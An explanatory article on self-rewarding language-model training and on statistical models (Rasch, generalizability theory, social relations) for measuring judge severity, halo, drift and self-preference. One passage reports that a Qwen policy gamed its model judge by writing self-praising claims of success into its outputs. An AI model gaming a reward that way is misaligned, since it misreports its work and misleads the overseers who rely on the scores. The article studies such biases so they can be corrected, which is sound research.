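# Correcting self-preference and rater bias when language models grade their own training data

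## How a language model grades its own training data

In self-rewarding training, a language model scores its own answers and then learns from those scores. After a first phase of training on large amounts of text, developers train the model further to make its answers more useful, which requires some way to tell which answers are good. In mathematics and programming, a simple check is often enough, such as whether the final number is correct or the code passes its tests. Advice, summaries and essays have no such check, so a person or a model has to read and grade each answer.

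People originally did this grading. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to earn a high predicted reward. Human grading is slow and expensive, and language models have taken over much of it. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys the practice and its known faults: verdicts shift with an answer's length and its position in a comparison, and a grading model tends to favour models similar to itself.

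The policy is the model being trained, which writes the answers, and a judge is a language model that scores or compares answers. In self-rewarding training, one model does both jobs. This is inexpensive and requires no outside grader. But the judge's errors enter the data used to train the next policy, and because the policy and judge are the same network, those errors can also affect the next judge.

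### One round, step by step

The method goes back to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which used Llama 2 70B. In RLHF, the reward model stays frozen while the policy improves. The researchers wanted to remove this limit, and reasoned that if the policy did its own grading, the grading could improve too.

They first fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small, chosen set of examples) on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the grades in those examples, and the researchers kept only grades that ranked the answers as human annotators had. Then the rounds began, each with the same steps:

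1. A model writes new prompts. In the main experiments this was a separate, fixed model.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt. Random sampling makes them differ.
3. The same model receives a grading instruction and scores each answer from 0 to 5. Scores vary from one attempt to the next, so it grades every answer three times and the average counts.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair. If all the scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
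5. Training on the pairs produces a new model, which starts the next round as both writer and grader.

Under the grading instruction, an answer earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on, up to a fifth for expert quality. The model writes a short justification before it gives the total.

Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% before the first round to 15.38% after it and 20.44% after the second. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. GPT-4 decided the wins, so the benchmark figures also depend on a model judge, though a different one. The loop also relied on another outside model, because comparisons by Anthropic's Claude 2 determined when each round of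 training stopped.

### Three ways to turn scores into an update

Suppose a tenant asks how to recover a deposit from a landlord who does not reply. The policy writes four answers, A to D, and grades each ten times. Their average scores are 3.2, 4.1, 4.6 and 4.8 out of 5. The training method determines what the policy learns from these scores.

Yuan and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It trains on pairs of answers and needs no separate reward model. Here the pair is D over A, and training reduces the loss

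−log σ( β · [ log(π(D)/π_ref(D)) − log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) ] )

In this formula, π(D) is the probability the policy gives to answer D, and π_ref(D) is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the policy before the update. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly training keeps the policy near the reference. A lower loss means D has become more probable relative to A. The update is largest when the policy still favors the losing answer.

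The scores determine the winner and the loser but are not part of the formula, so 4.8 against 3.2 counts the same as 4.8 against 4.7 would. The formula doesn't use answers B and C.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses all four. It is a form of reinforcement learning: the policy writes a group of answers, each answer receives a reward, and the update makes better-rewarded answers more likely. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread:

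advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group's mean score is 4.175 and the standard deviation is about 0.62. Answer D gets an advantage of +1.01, and every token in it becomes more likely in proportion to that advantage. Answer A gets −1.58. Answer B scored 4.1 but gets −0.12 because the other answers in its group scored higher on average. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for moving away from a reference model keep the policy from changing too fast. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers and got its rewards from a separate reward model, but GRPO works with any source of scores, including the policy itself.

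Filtering by a score threshold is the simplest of the three methods. The developer keeps every answer above a cutoff, fine-tunes the policy on those answers, and repeats. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a version called ReST that raises the cutoff in successive steps. With a cutoff of 4.5, the developer keeps answers C and D, and training treats them as equally good. The developer discards A and B, so training doesn't penalize them. *DeepSeekMath* identifies this as the main difference from GRPO, which makes bad answers less likely as well as making good ones more likely.

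| Answer | Score | DPO on best and worst | GRPO advantage | Filter at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | loser | −1.58 | out |
| B | 4.1 | no role | −0.12 | out |
| C | 4.6 | no role | +0.69 | in |
| D | 4.8 | winner | +1.01 | in |

Developers often combine a filter with a later stage of reinforcement learning. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to predict how a terminal, a website or a phone will respond to a command. For the fine-tuning stage, a general reasoning model wrote three candidates for each of 10,250 queries, and an independent judge picked the best. The team discarded a query if even its best candidate fell below a minimum score, which left 7,094 examples, or 69.2% of the queries.

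### Grading formats and their current use

A judge can deliver its verdict as a direct score, as a choice between two answers, or as a series of yes/no decisions.

Yuan and colleagues' 0-to-5 scale is a direct score. The Qwen Team used a more detailed version for reinforcement learning, in which a judge gives each prediction 1 to 5 points on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the average becomes the reward. They mixed this reward with automatic correctness checks at a ratio of nine to one. They added the checks because the policy had learned to praise its own work in its predictions, for example by saying that the operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and the judge rewarded it. The team also narrowed what each criterion covered and showed the judge only the prediction.

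In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for models that reason about sound, uses a copy of the policy to compare each new line of reasoning with a reference, and adds the result to a reward for a correct final answer. With pairwise comparison, the judge doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means, but each verdict provides little information. When the Qwen Team tried a pairwise reward, training converged slowly, and the judge's preference became unstable and added noise when both candidates looked plausible.

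A yes/no rubric breaks quality into separate requirements, such as "names the legal deadline" and "suggests a written demand" for the tenant's question. The reward is the share of requirements the answer meets, or a weighted sum if some matter more. Shan and Shao (2026) explain in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that yes/no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, written critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a number, and scales with a description for each level lie in between.

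In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) at Apple and Johns Hopkins University took the rubric approach furthest toward self-supervision. They gave Qwen 3.6-27B a document on how it should behave. The model then wrote 14,274 training prompts and a rubric for each, answered the prompts, and graded its own answers. An answer's reward is the share of rubric items it meets multiplied by the share of the document's eight sections it complies with. An answer that meets four of five rubric items and complies with six of the eight sections would earn 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

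This reward was tried in two ways. In the filtering version, the model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and the answer with the best rubric score among those that complied with all eight sections became training data. Prompts with no compliant answer were dropped. In the other version, the product served as the reward for GRPO.

Developers of large commercial models also use self-grading. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models on tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the policy itself grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both its grading and its writing. DeepSeek uses this method to train specialist models for separate domains, whose abilities it later merges into one model. It still uses a small, varied set of human annotations. The report calls the resulting scores "highly robust", but the passage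 describing this method gives no figures to support that.

### Severity, halo, drift and self-preference

Examiners knew about most of these problems long before language models existed. An essay or oral examination has no answer key, and one person can seldom mark every candidate, so a mark depends partly on who gives it. Medical examiners call strict markers hawks and lenient ones doves. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* traces the observation to the physician William Osler in 1913. It also cites a British examination from the 1970s in which 46.3% of candidates passed in the group that included one known hawk, compared with 66.0% of the rest. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) analysed 142,030 marks from 1,259 examiners in a successor to that examination and found that differences in strictness accounted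 for 12% of the variation. Researchers in educational measurement, the field that studies how to assess people fairly, developed statistical models to estimate such differences and remove them.

Severity is a judge's tendency to give low scores to answers of a given quality, and leniency is the opposite. A judge 0.2 points more severe than the one in the example would give the four answers 3.0, 3.9, 4.4 and 4.6. The order of the answers and the gaps between their scores would stay the same, but a cutoff of 4.5 would let through one answer instead of two.

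Halo occurs when a rater's general impression affects the scores for separate criteria. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* gives the example of an examiner who lets a candidate's communication skills influence the marks for everything else. If an answer explains the deposit rules in warm, well-ordered prose but gets the deadline wrong, it deserves a high score for clarity, but a model judge might also give it a high score for accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ask the model for a single total, which would hide this error. With separate scores for each criterion, someone could at least check whether the scores rise and fall together suspiciously often.

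Drift is a change in a judge's standard over time. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, notes that human raters often drift, usually gradually, when they mark many candidates over hours or days. Fatigue does not affect a model with fixed weights, but self-rewarding training changes the weights, so the same Answer B might score 4.1 from the first model and 4.5 from the third. *What Is Missing* (2026) distinguishes a fixed judge, which is a frozen copy of the starting model, from a moving judge, which changes with the policy. A moving judge may get better at grading, but it also gives the policy a shifting target. The paper hypothesizes that a fixed judge is more stable.

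Self-preference is the extra credit a judge gives its own answers beyond what their quality and its general leniency explain. Hiding who wrote each answer may not prevent it, because the judge may still favour its own writing style. The grading instructions can add to the problem. In the grading prompt of Yuan and colleagues, the fourth point goes to an answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so part of the score rewards sounding like the kind of system that is doing the grading.

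Trusted human graders might give two answers 4.2 each, while the judge gives 4.4 to the one from another model and 4.7 to its own. The judge's leniency adds 0.2 points to both answers, and its self-preference adds another 0.3 to its own. Separating the two biases requires a trusted outside score and an answer the judge didn't write, but a basic self-rewarding round includes neither.

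## Statistical models that separate the rater from the work

A single score depends on both the quality of the work and the severity of the rater. To separate them, researchers in educational measurement have several raters score overlapping sets of work, then fit a statistical model with one number for the quality of each piece and another for the severity of each rater. The same approach can describe language models as judges, but in self-rewarding training the language model grades its own work, a complication that examinations seldom have.

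### The many-facet Rasch model

One of the most widely used is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. It treats a rating as a climb up the scale, one score at a time. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used it to study nine language models that rated hateful comments. For a judge that grades an answer, the equation is

log( P(k) / P(k−1) ) = quality − item difficulty − severity − threshold(k)

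P(k) is the probability that the judge gives score k. An item is one thing the judge rates, such as a rubric criterion, and high scores are rare on a difficult item. Each step from one score to the next has its own threshold, because a 5 may be much harder to earn than a 4. All the terms are measured in logits, the unit of log-odds. When the log-odds are 0, the two adjacent scores are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

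Suppose judges only pass or fail an answer. Its quality is 1, and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. For a lenient judge with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a pass are 1.5, a probability of 0.82. For a strict judge with a severity of +0.5, the log-odds are 0.5, a probability of 0.62. If the answer's quality were 4, the probabilities would be 0.99 and 0.97. The judges would still be one logit apart, but their probabilities would be closer because nearly any judge passes work that good.

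A longer scale works the same way. For example, a scale might have scores of 0, 1 and 2, with a threshold of −1 for the first step and +1 for the second. A judge with severity 0 would then give an answer of quality 1 a score of 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, for an average of 1.40. If the judge's severity rises to 0.5, the probabilities become 0.12, 0.55 and 0.33, and the average falls to 1.21.

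Because the terms only add and subtract, some of them cancel in comparisons. When one judge grades two answers on the same item, the difference in log-odds equals the difference in quality, however severe the judge is. The log-odds for a single answer graded by two judges differ by the difference in their severities. The comparison of two answers should be the same whichever judge makes it, a property Rasch practitioners call invariance.

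These models can separate a judge's strictness from the quality of the answers only if the judges' workloads overlap. If one judge grades only the first author's answers and another grades only the second author's, a lower average from the second judge could mean weaker answers or a stricter judge. Grading more answers in the same arrangement wouldn't show which.

### Slopes and local severity

The plain model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that all items separate strong work from weak equally well. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) consider both assumptions unrealistic in many settings. Generalized versions of the model multiply the right-hand side of the equation by a slope that depends on both the item and the rater.

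With the other terms at 0, a judge with a slope of 2 passes an answer of quality +1 with probability 0.88 and an answer of quality −1 with probability 0.12. For a judge with a slope of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. The two judges are equally severe, but the second judge's verdicts carry much less information about the answers. Letting the slope vary between judges means the model loses invariance, because the difference in log-odds between two answers now depends on which judge grades them.

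The model of Mignemi and colleagues also lets a rater's severity vary by subject. This local severity shifts every item score the rater gives that subject, so it can capture halo. Two further terms account for grading order. One lets a rating depend on the quality of the subject graded just before, and the other lets a rater's slope change gradually over a session. Uto's drift model instead lets severity change over time.

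Self-preference looks like a case of local severity, in which a judge is less severe with its own answers than with others, but it needs its own term in the model. Mignemi and colleagues assume that raters are never themselves rated, and they treat each rater's local severities as random draws around an average of zero. If a judge favoured its own work, such a model would pull the estimate of that favouritism towards zero and count part of it as general inconsistency.

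### How generalizability theory splits the variance

Generalizability theory estimates how much the scores would change with another judge, another wording of the instructions or another attempt. It splits the variance of the scores into a share for each of these sources and for their combinations. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with simulated data, in which three language models rate 120 written requests. Each model rates every request five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric, for 7,200 ratings in all.

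| Source of variance | What it reflects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | differences in quality (the signal) | 67.5% |
| Models | severity of the models | 4.8% |
| Wordings | severity of the wordings | 3.3% |
| Responses × models | models rank responses differently | 9.5% |
| Responses × wordings | wordings rank responses differently | 3.2% |
| Models × wordings | a wording's severity depends on the model | 0.5% |
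| All three together | rankings specific to a model and wording | 4.5% |
| Runs and the rest | variation between attempts | 6.7% |

The generalizability coefficient is the signal divided by the sum of the signal and all error that can change the ranking of responses. It excludes differences in severity, because they shift all scores equally. The coefficient is 0.74 for a single rating. When the same model repeats the task with the same wording, the median reliability of its scores is higher, at 0.93. The repeated scores share the model's peculiarities, so comparing them can't reveal those peculiarities.

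Repeated grading therefore helps little. Five runs with one model and one wording raise the coefficient only to 0.78, while one run with each of three models raises it to 0.87. The repeated grading in Yuan and colleagues' method reduces only the variation between attempts, shown in the last row of the table.

Self-preference belongs in the row for responses × models, because it raises some responses in one judge's ranking but not in another's. The analyst decides whether that row counts as error. If only the three chosen models will ever do the grading, the analyst can treat them as fixed and count their shared average preference as signal. In Kishore's example, with four wordings and three models, treating the models as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98. In a self-rewarding loop, the same choice would count the judge's preference for its own work as part of what the scores are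 supposed to measure.

More data can't remove this kind of error either. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the theory to 350,000 judgments of AI systems by nine model judges. Here the object of measurement is a system, not a single response. The error from judges that favour particular systems shrinks with the number of judges, but the number of test items has no effect on it. With one judge and unlimited items, the coefficient approaches

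system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

On MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, this ceiling was 0.60 across all nine judges and 0.80, the conventional minimum, across the six current ones. When judges compared pairs instead of giving scores, the ceiling was 0.99, although systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. A self-rewarding loop has only one judge, so adding prompts makes the average score more precise but does not reduce that judge's bias.

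*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how easily a reliability figure from one judge can mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten elements and got 4.72% of the element verdicts wrong. A standard measure of internal consistency was nearly the same for its verdicts (0.5223) as for error-free ones (0.5231). In simulations with the same error rate, the measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. With one judge and one prompt, nothing about the judge varies, so no variance can be attributed to it.

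### A term for self-preference

Psychologists use the social relations model to study groups whose members rate one another. It treats each rating as the sum of four parts: an overall mean, the rater's general tendency, how others generally see the person being rated, and something specific to the pair (Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2020, *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model*). The usual analysis leaves out self-ratings. *Self as the Target and the Perceiver* (Kwan, Diaz and colleagues, 2011) describes an extension that includes them, in which the part specific to the pair becomes the person's unique view of themselves.

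For model judges, the same idea gives

score of judge j for author m = quality of m − severity of j + self term of j (only when j = m)

The scores are averages over many prompts, on the log-odds scale. Imagine three models, X, Y and Z, which each grade all three models' answers:

| | Author X | Author Y | Author Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Judge Y | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Judge Z | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

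A basic self-rewarding loop with X as the policy produces only the top left score, 0.4, which is X's quality minus its severity plus its self term. A single score can't determine all three values, so the 0.4 could come from a good model that grades itself fairly, or from a mediocre one that grades all work leniently or overrates its own.

X and Y give four scores between them. The two self-scores minus the two scores the models give each other is (0.4 + 0.2) − (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4. The qualities and severities cancel, so 0.4 is the sum of the two self terms, but the scores don't determine how it divides between the models. All four scores fit exactly if X's self term is 0.4 and Y's is zero, in which case Y's answers are 0.5 better than X's and Y is 0.3 more severe. They also fit exactly if Y's self term is 0.4 and X's is zero, in which case Y's answers are only 0.1 better and Y is 0.7 more severe.

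The third model, Z, resolves this because it judges X and Y from outside the pair. Judge Z scores Y's answers 0.5 higher than X's, so Y's quality is 0.5 higher. Judge Y scores Z's answers 1.0 higher than X's. If X's quality is 0, the qualities of X, Y and Z are 0, 0.5 and 1.0. Judge X gives Y 0.5, which equals Y's quality, so X's severity is 0. Y scores Z's answers 0.3 lower than X does, and Z scores Y's answers 0.2 higher than X does, so the severities of X, Y and Z are 0, 0.3 and −0.2.

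Without self-preference, X would give itself 0, Y would give itself 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and Z would give itself 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2. They actually give themselves 0.4, 0.2 and 1.4, so the self terms are 0.4 for X, 0 for Y and 0.2 for Z.

The standard formulas for groups whose members rate each other also need at least three members. *Investigating Role of Big Five Personality Traits in Audio-Visual Rapport Estimation* (Hayashi, Kimura and colleagues, 2024) uses them to analyse how friends rate their rapport. The group size minus two appears in the denominator, so a group of two would mean dividing by zero. Three members are enough for the calculation, but the paper *ARRMA* puts the minimum for a round-robin group at four. Three language models provide nine scores for eight unknowns, which leaves one spare score to check the statistical model. Four provide sixteen scores for eleven unknowns, which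 leaves five.

#### Two simpler measures and what they mix in

Comparing a model's score for itself with the scores it gives others confuses self-preference with ability. Comparing its score for itself with the scores others give it confuses self-preference with how generously the model rates in general. Kwan and colleagues give the example of Avani, a singer who thinks her audition was poor but her friends' were worse. The judges give her 10 out of 10. She overrates herself by the first comparison and underrates herself by the second.

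The same happens with the three models:

| Model | Own score minus scores it gives others | Own score minus scores others give it | Self term |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −0.35 | +0.45 | 0.4 |
| Y | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.0 |
| Z | +0.95 | +0.55 | 0.2 |

X has the largest self term, but it looks modest by the first measure because its answers are the weakest. Z looks extremely biased by the same measure, mostly because its answers are the best. Y seems to underrate itself by the second measure, but it grades every model harshly.

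*Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticizes the first measure, which it describes as the usual one in research on model judges, and proposes comparing against trusted outside scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Ranking removes the effect of a judge's general leniency, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order.

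*TripleR*, by Schönbrodt, Back and Schmukle, presents a software package for analysing mutual ratings within human groups. The help page for its main function, *RR*, defines self-enhancement as the self-rating minus the rater's general tendency, the others' view and the group's average self-rating. Subtracting that average removes any self-preference the members share. For X, Y and Z, the index would be 0.2, −0.2 and 0, so Y would appear to underrate itself. Removing the shared part may be reasonable for finding which people in a group are unusually vain, but for training data it hides part of the error.

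#### When the additive model fails

The three self terms are only as reliable as the scores and assumptions behind them. If each score in the table has an independent standard error of 0.1, each self term has a standard error of about 0.16, so X's 0.4 would be distinguishable from zero but Z's 0.2 would not. Schönbrodt and colleagues point out that a single measure can't separate an effect specific to one judge-author pair from random error, so each judge has to grade more than one answer from each author.

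A more serious problem arises if a judge also shows family preference, which is extra credit for other models of its own family, such as an older version from the same developer. Suppose X and Z are relatives and each adds 0.3 to the other's score. X then gives Z 1.3 instead of 1.0, and Z gives X 0.5 instead of 0.2. The same calculation now produces self terms of 0.1 for X, 0.3 for Y and −0.1 for Z. Y appears to favour itself even though it scored itself impartially, because X and Z each overrate the other and so place Y too low by comparison.

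The one available check doesn't catch the mutual family preference between X and Z. In an additive table, the scores X gives Y, Y gives Z and Z gives X have the same sum as the scores X gives Z, Z gives Y and Y gives X. Both sums are 1.4 in the original table and 1.7 with the mutual preference, so they still match. If only X favoured Z, the sums would differ by 0.3 and the check would detect it. A sound design therefore needs more models, preferably unrelated ones, or an outside standard.

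Even a correct self term doesn't show why a judge scores its own work differently. The judge may recognize its own answers, or it may favor a style that it also writes in. The term can also be negative. In a blind experiment, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found a small effect against the judge's own work after controlling for quality and severity.

### Tastes that all judges share

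Suppose all three judges, including Z, add 0.3 to the score of any long answer, and only Z writes long answers. Z's real quality is then 0.7, but the calculation gives 1.0 because every score in Z's column contains the extra 0.3. The self terms don't change. The nine scores can't be used to separate the shared preference for length from quality, since both affect the table in the same way, so "quality" in these models means whatever the judges agree on.

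Leniency shared by all the judges also can't be detected from the scores. All nine scores would rise by 0.5 whether every judge became 0.5 more lenient or every author improved by that amount. Nestler and colleagues discuss a version of this problem, whether to assign the average rating to the raters or to the people rated, and call the choice rather arbitrary.

Kishore built a shared bias into the simulation to see which checks would detect it. The simulated models rewarded length more than the human raters did, by 0.23 points on the 0-to-5 scale for each standard deviation of length. The generalizability coefficient didn't fall, because the length bias added to the variance between responses, which counts as signal. That variance was 1.089 for the models and 0.871 for the humans. The combined model scores correlated at 0.88 with the human average and met the usual standards for automated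 scoring. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the difference between model and human scores with the length of each response.

Comparing the judges with trusted graders reveals the preferences the judges share. If trusted graders score Z's answers 0.7 above X's and the judges score them 1.0 above, the judges' shared preference accounts for 0.3 of the gap. Adding more judges is a poor substitute for this comparison, especially if they come from the same model family. In Anand's data, judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjustment for how they used the scale, so a panel from one developer provides less independent judgment than its size suggests. Judges from different developers may also share a preference, because they may have learned it from similar training data.

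### What to do when the model doesn't fit

Real ratings never match these equations perfectly, and researchers disagree about how to respond. Statisticians usually look for a better model. In the Rasch tradition, as Sachdeva and Boudol explain, the data must fit the model. Rasch researchers treat poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the concept being measured, and they would lose that information by adjusting the model.

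In one hate speech data set, 11,143 people rated comments on ten items, including one about genocide. The people who built the data set found that the thresholds for this item were miscalibrated, so they kept the statistical model and cut the item's response options from five to two. When nine language models used the original scales, their thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide were also out of order. In a disordered scale, the step to "strongly agree" can be easier than the step to "agree", so some response options have no clear range of their own. The language models still agreed well with one another on these ratings, with a reliability of 0.758 for violence, so agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

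Item response theory is the broader family of models that includes the Rasch model. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, favor the more flexible models in this family. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe two steps that add flexibility to a model with one slope shared by all items. The first gives each item its own slope, and the second adds a floor for the chance of success by guessing.

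Choi and colleagues gave seven judges each prompt in its original wording and with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Their model has separate slopes and thresholds for each version. They rejected a model with one common slope as too restrictive, because a judge may distinguish good answers from bad ones more sharply under one version than another. If the slopes differ, forcing them to be equal distorts other estimates. But their model also requires the thresholds to be in order, so it could not detect the disorder that Sachdeva and Boudol found.

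Choi and colleagues treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that the judge is fundamentally inadequate. Zhu objects that reliability also depends on how much the graded samples differ in quality, and a more detailed model of the judge doesn't change that.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used the misfit of a statistical model to study what raters find hard to judge. They fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and by 17 language models, then measured how far the actual ratings of each summary on each criterion were from the predicted ones. The two groups' quality estimates correlated at 0.37, but the sizes of their deviations correlated at only 0.15, because the groups found different things hard to judge. Language models had the most trouble with factual consistency, where 74.7% of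 cases were above the group's median deviation, compared with 50.8% for people. Cong and colleagues add that a large deviation can flag a case for closer inspection but doesn't identify the cause, which could be disagreement among raters, a poor statistical model or something that model leaves out.

Language models' ratings can also be too consistent for such an analysis. The Rasch model describes probabilities, and Kishore notes that highly consistent ratings are hard to analyse with statistical models that assume some variability. A judge at the lowest randomness setting may return the same score every time, but that score could still be unfair.

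For self-preference, the two approaches work best in sequence. If an analyst fits only qualities and severities to all nine scores of X, Y and Z, the differences between actual and fitted scores are 0.20, 0.07 and 0.13 for the self-scores, and zero or negative everywhere else. This pattern points to self-preference but gives the wrong sizes, since the true self terms are 0.4 for X, zero for Y and 0.2 for Z. The self-scores distort the estimates of quality and severity, so part of X's and Z's favouritism is wrongly attributed to Y. Adding one self term for each judge corrects all three figures and leaves one degree of freedom for checking the model. Adding a separate term for every pair of judge and author would fit any nine scores exactly, so the fit could not be used to check the model.

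## Crossed rating studies of severity, halo and drift in model judges

In a crossed rating study, every judge scores every item, so differences between the judges' averages can't come from the items. Human examiners rarely have time for this, but language models can do it easily. People or other models wrote most of the items in these studies, so the results show severity, halo and changes in a judge's standard, but not self-preference.

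The most thorough of these studies, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), audits essay grading. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any scores. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school examination. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays. The twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study. Each model graded each essay three times, and the study cost about $460.

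### Differences in severity

The Portuguese essays can earn up to 1,000 points, 200 for each of five criteria. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a gap of 219 points. The other ten judges fell in between, and all of them scored the essays lower than the humans did on average.

The judges' correlations with the human scores varied much less, from .47 to .56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, so a developer who used it to choose a judge would find Llama 3.3 (.50) and Sonnet 4.6 (.53) about equally good, even though their severity differs by more than a full scoring step on each criterion.

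The human scores for these essays come from websites that mark practice essays, with one score per essay and no information about who gave it. They are a weak basis for calling any judge too strict. The 219-point range compares the judges with one another, so it doesn't depend on the human scores.

The English essays allow a better comparison with people because two trained raters had scored each one. The two raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges tend to cover a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters', though two raters per set of essays give only a rough estimate of human variation.

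Sunkavalli then tested whether severity distorts the choice of judge, using a measure of agreement that, unlike correlation, partly reflects severity. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted these estimates from the judges' scores on the other half, and ranked the judges again by their agreement with the human scores. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was only .029 on the agreement scale, and chance alone could have produced one of .107. The audit therefore did not show that correcting for severity changes the rankings, but it could have detected only large reversals, so smaller ones remain possible.

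A judge's severity also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 was lenient on the Portuguese essays but stricter than the trained raters on all four sets of English essays, by 4% to 28% of the scale. Rewording the Portuguese instructions hardly changed the judges' order of severity (a rank correlation of .89), but rewording the English ones changed it considerably (.56). Asking for one total instead of five separate scores made some judges stricter and others more lenient. A severity estimate from one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

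On other tasks, models have been more lenient than people. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) compared GPT-4 with three trained people and an older machine-learning system that had learned from human scores. All five graded science teachers' comments on classroom videos, and GPT-4 was the most lenient. The standard deviation of the raters' severities was 0.5 logits when they judged whether a teacher had understood the pupils' ideas. Comments on how the teacher in the video had responded to those ideas leave more room for interpretation, and for these the standard deviation was 2.5 logits. The study included only one language model, so it can't show how much such models differ from one another.

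Sachdeva and Boudol measured severity in ratings of hateful comments, where a higher score means a more hateful comment. A judge with low severity therefore flags comments readily, and its users might well call it strict. They placed nine models on a scale calibrated with human ratings, using 70 comments each rated by more than 200 people. All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily (a correlation of .52), but models from the same company could differ greatly.

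Giving judges an official answer removes most of these differences. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended exam questions and grade all the answers. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 16.7% in the essay audit. The panel included only two models, but six configurations of stronger models gave nearly the same scores.

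Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference while the judges still had the official answer. When Lin also removed the official answer, agreement between judges fell from .888 to .628, where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Lin's judges also graded their own answers and showed no self-preference with the full rubric. But developers mostly use self-grading for tasks that have no official answer, so the results without an official answer are the better guide to a self-rewarding loop.

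### Repeating a call

The essay audit's repeated grades make it possible to separate differences between judges from differences between attempts. The variance of the Portuguese scores splits as follows:

| Source of variance | What it reflects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | differences in quality | 56.7% |
| Essay topics | differences between topics | 3.5% |
| Judges | severity | 16.7% |
| Judges × essays | judges rank essays differently | 14.3% |
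| Judges × topics | severity that depends on the topic | 1.0% |
| Attempts | variation between repeated grades | 7.8% |

The last four rows add up to 39.8%, all of which is error if a developer uses one judge's uncorrected score. Averaging three attempts cuts the last row to 2.6% and the total to 34.6%. Unlimited attempts would still leave the 32.0% that comes from the judge's severity and its particular preferences, so repetition can remove at most a fifth of this error.

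The judges needed little repetition to produce stable scores. Nine of the 12 reached the conventional standard of reproducibility in a single attempt, and the other three needed two. Much of the remaining variation came from the randomness setting Sunkavalli chose. The lowest setting removed between 38% and 100% of that variation, depending on the judge, and changed average severity by no more than 9 points out of 1,000.

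Stable scores were not necessarily accurate. On the English essays, Sunkavalli compared each judge's typical error with the typical difference between the two trained raters. Even the best judge's error was smaller than the raters' difference on only one of the four essay sets. On another set, scored on a 12-point scale, that judge's typical error was 3.54 points, while the raters typically differed by 1.88.

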